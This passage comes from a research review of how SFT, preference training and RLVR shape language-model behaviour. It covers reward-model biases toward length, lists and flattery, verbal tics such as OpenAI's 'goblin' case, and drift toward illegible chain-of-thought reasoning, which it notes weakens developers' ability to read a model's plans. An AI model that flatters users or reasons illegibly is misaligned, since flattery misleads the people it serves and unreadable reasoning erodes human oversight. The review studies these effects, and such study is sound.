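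The base model associated African American English with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and Standard American English with neutral ones. This pattern persisted after training with DPO, with another method that trains directly on preference pairs, and with a reinforcement-learning method that uses a reward model. A Mistral base model had a different pattern, which also persisted after DPO. The preference data covered helpfulness and harmlessness in general, so they probably did little to train the models to treat the two dialects alike.

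More exposure to the dialect didn't remove the pattern either. The team had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate about 75,000 training samples into African American English and ran DPO on them, but associations shifted only somewhat towards that dialect.

Barnhart and colleagues also report that SFT before preference training "calcifies" biases. DPO changed the scores for personality traits by an average of 0.175 without earlier SFT, and by 0.053 with it. For occupation scores, the average change was −0.022 without SFT and 0.077 with it, but positive and negative changes can cancel out in an average. Combining each average with its standard deviation gives a better measure of the typical change, which for occupation scores was about 0.08 in both cases. In the other five comparisons, which include the trait scores above and prompts that name a racial group, earlier SFT made the typical change between 70%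 and 96% smaller. The results therefore support the claim better than the averages suggest, although they come from one base model and one SFT dataset.

This result raises the possibility that SFT has so much influence partly because it usually comes first. A base model doesn't write like an assistant, so whichever stage turns it into one has the most to change. *Value Drifts* always ran SFT before preference training, so it can't separate the effect of SFT itself from the effect of going first. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) found that SFT changed a model's weights much more than GRPO did, especially in the middle layers. But Shenfeld and colleagues' results on forgetting showed that a large change in weights needn't mean a large change in behaviour.

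Barnhart and colleagues trained on far less data than commercial developers use. Their tests of Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct led them to suspect that heavier training can alter these biases, but only by introducing new ones.

### Large changes during reinforcement learning

Reflection AI's experience with Beam is compatible with the Gemini result, although the two seem to conflict. Beam's state after SFT predicted many of its later behaviours, but reinforcement learning could still dramatically change how common they were. A behaviour can be predictable even if its frequency changes. Suppose three habits appear in 2%, 10% and 20% of responses after SFT, and in 6%, 30% and 60% after reinforcement learning. Each has become three times as common, but their order is the same.

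Google DeepMind's finding differs because it concerns the levels themselves. But the two companies used different rewards and measured different behaviours, and a reward that is relevant to a behaviour can override what SFT taught. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Its opponent was cooperative, so defecting gave a high payoff, and the model learned to defect. It also became more selfish in other tests, such as deciding how to share a sum of money.

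Reinforcement learning might amplify a default that doesn't affect the reward. Geodesic considers a model that can express either happiness or distress while completing a coding task, and gets the same reward either way. In Geodesic's toy model, whichever manner is more common at the start can become even more common. If this happens in real models, SFT would determine which manner a model ends up with, and reinforcement learning would determine how often users see it.

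## Which habits of style does preference training reward by accident?

Preference training rewards a habit by accident when the responses judges prefer show it more often than the ones they reject. Length and lists are the best-documented cases. OpenAI also traced frequent mentions of goblins in one generation of models to a reward meant for something else. Preference training could plausibly explain why models overuse words such as "delve" and phrases of the form "not X but Y", but no one has shown that it does.

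To attribute a habit to preference training, researchers need evidence that the judges or the reward model favour it and that training on their judgements makes it more common. Many studies test only one of these claims.

### Length

Answer length was an early example. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used PPO to train LLaMA-7B models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgements of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD has synthetic preferences between replies in a conversation. Answers became longer with all three datasets. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin.

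They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. An automated judge then compared each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model it started from.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
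| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because training made the WebGPT model's answers so much longer that few length bins contained answers from both before and after. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%, which is still small.

Training for length must have changed more than the length of the answers, because an automated judge's preference for long answers would not fully explain how well the length-only models did. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as long as those of the model trained on the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight answers from the SFT model gave a higher average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged the length-only model from filling space with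 repetition, so it learned to add description instead.

The bias toward longer answers came mainly from the reward models. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the training pairs so that length gave no advantage, the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

### When only the style differs

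Longer answers often contain more information, so raters may have good reason to prefer them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate style by building pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Four open reward models and three commercial language models evaluated the pairs, using 100 questions per feature. People also compared the pairs, with three votes on each.

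The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one higher in 60.1%. People usually preferred structure too, and the models' scores differed from their preferences on only about 15% of those pairs, so this bias mostly matches human taste. For vagueness and jargon, the scores differed from the human majority's preference more than half the time.

For sycophancy, the commercial language models chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The reward models were closer to people. Developers who replace human raters with a language model may therefore reward flattery more.

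The flattering versions in the test were crude, with lines such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", so the result doesn't show that people are immune to flattery. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments with 2,405 participants, who preferred and trusted assistants that endorsed their side of a personal conflict, even though the endorsement made the participants less willing to repair it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) also cites evidence that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Raters who are trying to reward accuracy can therefore reward style by accident.

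Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the collection of preference data that all four reward models had learned from. When only one response in a pair was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

The models' 89.5% preference for structure in the test pairs shows that they favour it consistently, but not how strongly. The two responses in each test pair had nearly the same content, so even a tiny bonus for lists could make the list win almost every time. Responses in ordinary pairs also differ in content, which often decides the choice, so the gap between the 65.5% preference there and the 89.5% in the test pairs doesn't establish that training amplified the preference.

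The strength of the preference determines how far training can move the model. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in reward. A preference of 54.4% then corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.544/0.456), or 0.176. At the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, this multiplies the odds of jargon by exp(0.176/0.05), or about 34. If 10% of responses contained jargon before training, 79% would contain it at the optimum. The calculation assumes that the reward model learns exactly this difference and attributes it to jargon. Under those assumptions, a preference too weak for raters to notice could put jargon in most of a model's answers.

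A model trained with DPO can learn the same shortcuts directly from its training pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines datasets in which one model wrote the preferred responses and another wrote the rejected ones. The two sets of responses differed so clearly in length and formatting that a simple classifier could separate them. The paper links these shortcuts to unstable training and worse performance, but it doesn't vary length and formatting directly to establish that the shortcuts are the cause.

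### Measuring what a reward model pays for

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, introduced a measure called feature imprint, which estimates how much reward goes with each feature when the others are held constant. They divide features into "targets", which developers want the reward model to learn, and "spoilers", which it learns by accident. The estimate comes from a regression:

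reward = a + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + error

Here a is a baseline for the prompt, each f is 1 if the response has that feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each b is that feature's imprint.

The researchers applied this to a small open reward model before and after it was trained on Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Training raised the imprint of harmlessness, a target, from −0.85 to 2.09, so harmless text went from losing reward to gaining it. Training also lowered the imprint of eloquence, a spoiler, from 1.40 to 0.81, but eloquent text still earned extra reward.

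An imprint differs from the selective advantage in Reflection AI's equation, which includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany a feature. Suppose 60% of eloquent responses are harmless, compared with 50% of the others, and no other feature matters. The average reward of eloquent responses is then higher by

0.81 + (0.60 − 0.50) × 2.09 = 1.02.

Of the total of 1.02, eloquence itself accounts for 0.81 and harmlessness for the remaining 0.21. Training would respond to the total, but a developer who wanted to stop rewarding eloquence directly would need to know the 0.81 figure.

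The measure depends on which features are listed and how accurately they are labeled. If eloquent responses share some rewarded quality that isn't on the list, the regression includes that quality's effect in its estimate for eloquence. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the labels, and some changed when the researchers used a different model. They also had another model rewrite a sample of responses in a different tone, keeping the meaning as close as possible. The reward model's agreement with human choices dropped from 74% to 71%, so tone alone could change some of its decisions, though not many.

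### Why do models overuse certain words?

Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that is "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Counting repetitions therefore isn't enough to identify a tic, since a technical term may need repeating. In their review, which contains no new measurements, they conclude that the mechanism behind overused words is unsettled and that there is little comparable data on the newest models.

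Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback could be responsible for the overuse of certain words. They gave the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and asked them to continue. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the instruct model's. "Firstly" rose from 2.4 to 119.2. The instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves.

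Some of the most striking increases start from very low counts. "Nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, but the base model had used it only once or twice in 2.3 million words. Like Mahapatra's comparison of base and finished models, this comparison covers all of fine-tuning, not only preference training. Juzek and Ward point out that no one had linked instruction tuning to overused words. But Sun and colleagues showed experimentally that SFT data alone can give a model a recognisable style, so the words could have come from the SFT examples.

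Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer text that contains these words. For each of 30 abstracts, they took many versions written by the instruct model and paired the one that scored highest for overused words with the one that scored lowest. They recruited 400 participants in Africa and Asia, where AI companies often hire raters, and excluded nearly half for inattention or rushing. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

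The statistical evidence for this preference is weaker than the paper reports. The main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but its reported p-value tests whether the preference rate differs from zero, when it should test whether the rate differs from 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference rate of 52.4% is 1.5 standard errors above an even split, with a p-value of about 0.13.

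The experiment also didn't cover "delve", which Juzek and Ward removed along with 20 other well-known "AI words" because people had started to react against them. "Nuanced" stayed in, and people chose the word-heavy version in only 46.6% of ratings when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% otherwise. This comparison was unplanned, but it suggests that a word can lose its appeal once readers recognise it as a habit of chatbots. Raters may have liked "delve" before it became notorious, but a test run afterwards can't show whether they did.

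A small preference could have a large effect, but perhaps not large enough to explain why "underscore" became 29 times as common. By the same calculation as for jargon, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of a feature by 6.8 at β = 0.05. The full increase would require a stronger preference, a weaker penalty, or a contribution from SFT. Participants were also comparing abstracts that differed in many words, so the preference for any single word was probably smaller.

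### Do raters pass on their own habits?

Some commentators have suggested that words such as "delve" come from the English spoken by raters in particular countries. Juzek and Ward note that no follow-up research has confirmed this.

A small experiment tested whether models trained on preferences from different countries would write differently. Researchers used DPO to train one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B for each of four countries (the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico), using about 600 preference pairs from that country's raters. The pairs came from conversations that weren't about values or controversial subjects. The US and UK models then answered 30 neutral prompts several times, giving 290 responses in total.

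Across 22 measures of style, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the US and UK models was 0.147. Only three differences were statistically reliable, and all were small. The US model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, while the UK model used more question marks. A classifier trained on all 22 measures identified the right model 52.7% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

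Even the 0.147 divergence may be mostly noise. The researchers sorted each measure into 50 bins, with only about 145 responses per model. If responses filled most of the bins, two samples from the same model would show a divergence of roughly 0.08 by chance. Each country also had only one training run, so the random order of the training data could explain some of the rest. The researchers also found no reliable sign that a model's answers to survey questions matched its raters' country better than other countries.

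This is weak evidence against the idea that raters pass on national habits, because the model and datasets were very small. Commercial developers train on far more preferences, and a difference too small to detect here could grow with more training.

### "Not X but Y" and "rather than"

Many readers have noticed that chatbots often reject one description before offering another, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey." *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) compared how often three Claude models and human writers did this in seven genres. In speeches, the models did it 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people did it 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, people did it more often, 8.2 times compared with 1.3 for the models. The other five genres showed no significant difference, and Boggia acknowledges that neither of the two significant results would remain significant after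 a strict correction for testing seven genres.

The software that finds the figure may also overcount it in human text, because people often use "not" and "but" for ordinary contrasts. When Boggia checked an Italian version, 82% of its matches in model-written text were genuine, but only 17% of those in human text were. If the English version makes similar mistakes, models exceed people in speeches by more than the counts show, and most of their apparent shortfall in informal answers disappears.

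Boggia thinks RLHF is probably the decisive cause, because raters tend to like confident and emphatic answers. But the study has no base model for comparison, and Boggia says this explanation is inferred from research on single words.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. They found that the frequency of "rather than" in computational linguistics papers rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. They also asked models to write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Given 2019 abstracts, GPT-4o used the phrase 0.08 times per 1,000 words and GPT-6 Sol 1.98 times, compared with 0.11 in the original papers. Heavy use therefore isn't common to all chat models and seems to have appeared in OpenAI's models after GPT-4o.

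The team tested whether judges reward "rather than" by comparing preferred and rejected responses in four open preference datasets, adjusting for length. They also had four open reward models score sentences with and without a "rather than" clause. As a control, they replaced what followed "rather than" with an equally long clause that made no contrast. The datasets' judges favoured the construction, and the reward models scored it higher.

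Instructions to be honest also made models clarify what they didn't mean more often. This result comes from an existing dataset whose creators assigned instructions at random, so it is good evidence that the instructions caused the increase. A model asked to be honest may do this to avoid overclaiming.

But training on such preferences didn't spread the phrase in the one case the team could follow. Tülu 3's preference data was among the four datasets they had analysed. They tested the 8B model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, and the phrase was no more common in the final model than after SFT. This may be because, under the selection equation, a rare phrase with a slight advantage spreads slowly, so a longer run might have made it common. Zamaraeva and colleagues only conjecture that preference training explains the phrase in commercial models, whose preference data is secret.

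They also explain how raters could reward a phrase that readers come to dislike. Two of the researchers labelled uses of "rather than" without knowing which year they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses. An average 2026 paper contains about eight uses. If each has a one-in-ten chance of annoying the reader, the chance that at least one does is

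1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%,

which is close to the team's finding that about half of the 2026 papers contained a use that annoyed a given annotator. A rater comparing two short replies might see the phrase once and find it precise. The cost appears only with repetition, which a comparison of single replies can't measure.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward caused a verbal tic to spread. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the words were concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with the setting as without it.

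The setting's instructions to use playful language explain some of this. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined, though no one had intended it to favor them.

Developers applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions also rose without them, by nearly the same proportion. We would expect this if training raised the word's logit by the same amount in both situations. For a rare word, adding 1 to the logit multiplies the probability by about 2.7, whether it started at one in a thousand or one in a million.

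Some of the model's responses then became SFT data for later models. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, but its SFT data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and it used those words more than GPT-5.4 did. It may have picked up the habit through SFT, although the habit began with a reward in an earlier model. OpenAI also found tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

The case is stronger here than for "delve" or "rather than", because there is evidence both that the reward favoured the habit and that the habit grew during training. However, OpenAI reports that the words scored higher in 76.2% of datasets without saying how much higher. It also doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, which would be the most direct test. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but removing the instructions could have caused that without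 any change to the model.

### Why answers become more alike

Judges may also favour text simply because it is familiar. This would make a model's most common choices even more common, but it wouldn't introduce a new habit.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that language models acting as judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Human raters seem to have a similar bias, which researchers call typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

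To see its effect, suppose the reward is

r = r_task + α · log π₀

where r_task is the reward for doing the task well, π₀ is a response's probability under the starting model, and α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives

π* ∝ π₀^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_task/β )

Typicality bias raises the original ratio between the probabilities of two equally good responses to the power 1 + α/β. Without the bias, α is zero and the ratio stays the same. Suppose a model picks one of two equally good synonyms 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α/β is 1, we square both numbers and rescale them to add up to 100%, which gives 69% and 31%. If α/β is 4, the result is 88% and 12%.

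The rarest options lose the largest proportion of their probability. If a model has four equally good ways to open a letter, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, then at α/β = 1 they become 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.7%. The most common opening becomes about a third more likely, while the rarest falls to about a seventh of its former probability, although no one meant to discourage it.

If raters reward familiar wording, the choice between two synonyms affects the reward even when it doesn't affect the quality of the answer. This is an exception to the prediction that features unrelated to the task stay as they were. Collecting more preferences doesn't solve the problem, because the reward model then learns the raters' bias more accurately.

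The formula is a simplification that works best for comparing responses of similar length. Every extra token lowers the probability of a whole response, so taken literally the formula would favour very short answers, the opposite of the bias Singhal and colleagues found. It also assumes that the text raters find familiar is the kind the starting model already tends to write. If the two differ, typicality bias can reverse a model's preferences. Suppose an SFT model writes "delve into" 60% of the time and "explore" 40%, while in text familiar to raters "delve into" appears 20% of the time and "explore" 80%. With α/β = 1, we multiply the two sets of probabilities and rescale, and "delve into" falls to 27%. A general taste for familiar text therefore can't explain why models overuse words that were rare in human writing.

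A loss of variety isn't proof of typicality bias either. Small gradient steps can favour the more common of two equally rewarded options, and so can Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the loss to training objectives that overemphasise a narrow set of preferred responses. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to train models on preferences with and without the bias, keeping the rest of the training the same.

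Not all fine-tuning makes a model less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that models can start out less or more varied than the text they are meant to match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both problems.

Even when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, it may still be able to produce others. Zhang and colleagues proposed a prompting method called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). A prompt couldn't restore variety that was permanently lost. The benefit may not come from the stated probabilities, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with simply asking for many answers, using questions that have many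 valid ones. With 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the possibilities using verbalized sampling and 92.4% using the simpler request, while GPT-4o covered 87.2% and 92.8%.

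## When does the language of a model's reasoning drift?

RLVR usually scores only the final answer, so a model can change the wording of its chain of thought without losing reward. The clearest signs of drift come from small base models learning a task they could barely do before. There is much weaker evidence that models have to move away from readable language to become highly accurate.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, use proofs and experiments to study when the language of a model's reasoning drifts. They define language drift as new, non-standard ways of writing, which can be hard or impossible for people to read. In their mild example, written in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means "Only owners can merge". More severe drift is a safety problem because developers read chains of thought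 to check what a model is planning.

### Drift as distance from human text

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( H(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) )

where H is the distribution of chains of thought and answers that people would write. Nobody can calculate H, so the proofs treat it as unknown but fixed.

This direction of the KL divergence is large when a model stops writing things that people would write, but it increases only slightly when the model adds strange text. If half of a model's responses follow H exactly and the other half are gibberish, its drift is only ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that always gives the same clear, correct solution has infinite drift, because it assigns zero probability to every other solution a person might write.

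### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller first prove that RLVR permits unlimited drift. They represent a training run as any sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls. They then construct a policy that responds to each prompt with the chain of thought people would be least likely to write, followed by the correct answer. This policy earns the highest possible reward, so a training run can mix it with the starting policy and gradually increase its share without the reward ever falling. Ordinary human reasoning becomes rarer at each step. When the starting policy's share has fallen to one in a thousand, drift has risen by about ln 1,000, or 6.9, and it can keep rising without limit as that share shrinks further.

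For SFT, they prove that drift has a finite upper limit. Here a training run is any sequence of policies whose loss on the example distribution never rises. The proof assumes that this distribution gives at least a tiny probability to everything a person could write. If the model's probability for any such text fell towards zero, the loss would grow without limit, so the model always gives human text some probability.

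However, that limit can be very loose. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of the example responses, and the KL divergence of the examples from the model starts at 1. The phrase could then fall to about two in a million of the model's responses without forcing the divergence above 1. In practice, SFT would bring the phrase close to 10% because training reduces the loss, but the theorem requires only that the loss doesn't rise. The limit also depends on how closely the examples resemble human writing.

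The third theorem is that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. To get the maximum reward, a model must always give the correct answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so by the definition above, a model that never does has infinite drift. Mixing a little of this perfect policy into the best policy within a given limit raises the reward. Since no policy within the limit has a higher reward than the best one, the mixture must lie outside the limit.

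Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may be unable to keep reasoning readable without harming performance. The theorem doesn't establish this, because the drift it requires can come from the answers alone. They acknowledge this but argue that on a problem people find hard, a model that kept human reasoning would have to follow incorrect reasoning with correct answers. The reasoning would then no longer mean what it appeared to mean.

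But a model has another option, which is to write the reasoning that people write when they get the answer right. Suppose people solve a problem 90% of the time. A model could reach 99.9% in this way with a drift of

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) = 0.37

and every chain of thought would be one that a person might have written. If people solve the problem only once in a thousand attempts, reaching 99% would take a drift of 4.6. The argument for unavoidable drift is stronger on problems that nobody can solve yet, where good human reasoning may hardly exist. Sullivan and Koller also point out that they don't know how quickly the best attainable reward rises with drift, and that some tasks may need very little.

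### Why new tasks might matter

The theorems show what RLVR permits, but not that it causes drift. Sullivan and Koller say this explicitly and note that an SFT run could even drift more than an RLVR run on the same task. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point.

They hypothesize that drift is a side effect of learning something new. If a base model can already solve a task some of the time, RLVR can raise its score by making those solutions more common, and their wording stays the same. If it can't, training has to reinforce unfamiliar behaviour, and unfamiliar wording may become more common too because the reward doesn't discourage it.

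To test this, they trained three base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They chose models small and weak enough to find an easy dataset hard. After searching for good settings, they trained each model five times with DAPO and five times with SFT, changing only the random seed, for 30 runs in total.

They measured legibility because no one can measure drift from H directly. They cut each chain of thought off at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models read each fragment without seeing the question and guessed which answer the original model had given. A guess counted as right if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. In a second test, the readers were the other runs of the same model trained by the same method.

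The table shows the difference in legibility between RLVR and SFT, summarised over the cut-off points. A negative number means readers had more trouble following the RLVR model. Because SFT gave Llama and Gemma higher accuracy than RLVR did, and Qwen lower accuracy, the figures compare checkpoints with similar accuracy.

| Model | Base accuracy (first answer / last answer) | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after SFT | Legibility gap, outside readers | Legibility gap, other runs as readers |
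|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% / 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 2% / 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 41% / 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Base accuracy has two figures because the base models went on to invent and answer more questions after the original one, and the reward counted only the last answer. Qwen's first or last answer was right in about 61% of cases, so roughly two-thirds of its gain could come from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had far fewer correct answers to build on. Only these two models had reasoning that was harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT, as the hypothesis predicts.

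The drift was mild. One RLVR-trained Llama model, asked the price of a $100 dog grooming after a 30% discount, wrote "The cost of the dog is $100" but still reached the right answer of $70. In another problem, Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25. A person can still follow both. To check whether the models were using what they wrote, Sullivan and Koller replaced the chain of thought with one written for a different question. The probability of the original answer fell on average in every run they tested.

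The experiment supports the idea that RLVR leaves wording freer than SFT does, but it is limited as evidence of drift because it compares the two trained versions without reporting how legible the base models were. SFT taught the models to imitate clear, human-written solutions, so the gap could exist even if RLVR had made nothing harder to read. The readers may also have seen GSM8K solutions during training, which would make the SFT models' style easier for them to read.

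The models also differ in more than novelty. Qwen is larger than the other two, and a different developer pretrained it on different data. Training one model on several tasks of increasing novelty would be a cleaner test.

Sullivan and Koller interpret the last column as evidence that each RLVR run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction, since the runs read one another's fragments poorly. The result could also mean that the RLVR models all wrote less clearly in similar ways. To tell which, we would need to know whether each run reads its own fragments better than those of the other runs, but no run was tested on its own fragments.

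The researchers acknowledge that they used only small models and a single dataset, and that the drift fell far short of the illegible reasoning some leading models produce. They also haven't yet tested the third theorem in an experiment.

### Mixed languages

The best-known case of drift in a large model is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training it by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The training rewarded only correct final answers and the use of tags around the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

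For R1, the team began with SFT on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They also added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. They report that this reward slightly reduced performance, based on a test with a 7-billion-parameter model. In that test, language consistency stayed stable with the reward and slowly deteriorated without it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. These results may not hold for other kinds of readability.

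If keeping a model to one language makes it perform worse, one reason could be that mixing languages helps it reason. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared models from several stages of training on 500 mathematics problems. When the problems were in Chinese, the base model Qwen2.5-32B switched language in 14.8% of its answers, the version with SFT and RLHF in 8.8%, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model trained with RLVR, in 77.4%. When the problems were in English, QwQ-32B-Preview switched in only 0.6%.

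Other models fit the pattern less well. R1's training included a reward for keeping to one language and R1-Zero's did not, yet R1 switched languages in 27.1% of its answers to Chinese prompts and R1-Zero in 10.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that their decoding method may explain this, since they always took the most probable token instead of sampling.

Their stronger evidence comes from checkpoints of a single smaller model, in which language mixing increased steadily during reinforcement learning. Among answers to the same question, those that mixed languages also scored better than those that didn't. Mixing therefore had a positive selective advantage in the selection equation, meaning that the reward favoured it even though no one had targeted it.

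Some language switches have an obvious use. QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes wrote the English word "undefined" in Chinese text. The word takes one token, while the Chinese alternatives each take two and are more ambiguous. When Li and colleagues blocked English words on Chinese prompts, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. The block itself may have caused part of that drop by forcing the model into wording it rarely produces. On fill-in problems from China's college entrance exam, the same block improved accuracy, so the model was also switching languages on problems where this made it less accurate.

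Sullivan and Koller point out that language mixing may not count as drift under their definition, because bilingual people also switch languages mid-thought. A model can also drift towards a single language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) warns that GRPO can amplify the language imbalance a model picked up in pretraining.

But RLVR doesn't always change the language a model reasons in. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. The base models had never done so in 1,000 chains of thought, even when the question was in Greek. After SFT, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. They then applied RLVR to a Qwen model with a reward for accuracy alone, and the figure was still 98.2%. The same training did reduce the share of answers that weren't in the requested format, from 24% to 2.5%, while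 a control run with random rewards showed no such improvement.

One explanation is that rare habits spread slowly, as the selection equation predicts. Only about 2% of the Greek model's chains of thought weren't in the language of the question, whereas the base model Qwen2.5-32B mixed languages in 14.8% of its answers. If both habits had the same selective advantage, language mixing in Qwen2.5-32B would at first spread about six times as fast as a return to English in the Greek model. Reasoning in English may also have had no advantage in the Greek model, and the result is consistent with either explanation.

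### Illegible reasoning

Some leading models write reasoning that people can't follow. Sullivan and Koller reprint an excerpt of reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5, from a METR evaluation, that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." They suggest that such language arose during RLVR on new tasks. This explanation fits their hypothesis, but outsiders can't check it without GPT-5's earlier checkpoints.

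A 2025 paper by Jose reported illegible chains of thought in several reasoning models, including R1. Sullivan and Koller say the paper found that removing the illegible parts considerably reduced performance, which suggests that the models could use text that people can't read. But much of the evidence about R1 no longer holds.

The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, changing only the company that hosted the model. In both runs, R1 answered difficult science questions without multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning was. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No response in the new run scored above 5, while about 20–30% of the original responses had scored 7 or more, depending on how one counts them.

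R1's error rate also fell with the new host, from 40.3% to 28.8% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions where its original reasoning had been most illegible. Most of the gibberish therefore seems to have come from a faulty installation rather than from R1's training.

Jose called the criticism "pretty convincing" and agreed that the paper doesn't support some of its claims, but still defends the finding that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. In 100 samples for each of 100 questions, more legible reasoning wasn't consistently more accurate. Illegible text could also help a model more than no text but less than clear reasoning, which the rerun didn't test.

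The case is a warning about measuring drift. Anyone can download R1, which is not true of GPT-5, yet researchers still mistook an error in how it was being run for an effect of its training.

### Sixty runs from one model

If a reward leaves much of a model's behaviour unconstrained, chance may determine how the model ends up behaving. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, studied an extreme case in which a model chose its own reward. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, with GRPO on 2,400 prompts, most of them about the model itself. After each answer, the model had to choose a reward from 0 to 9, without being given any criteria. In half of the runs, the question asking for the reward also included a statement that this was a chance for the model to shape itself.

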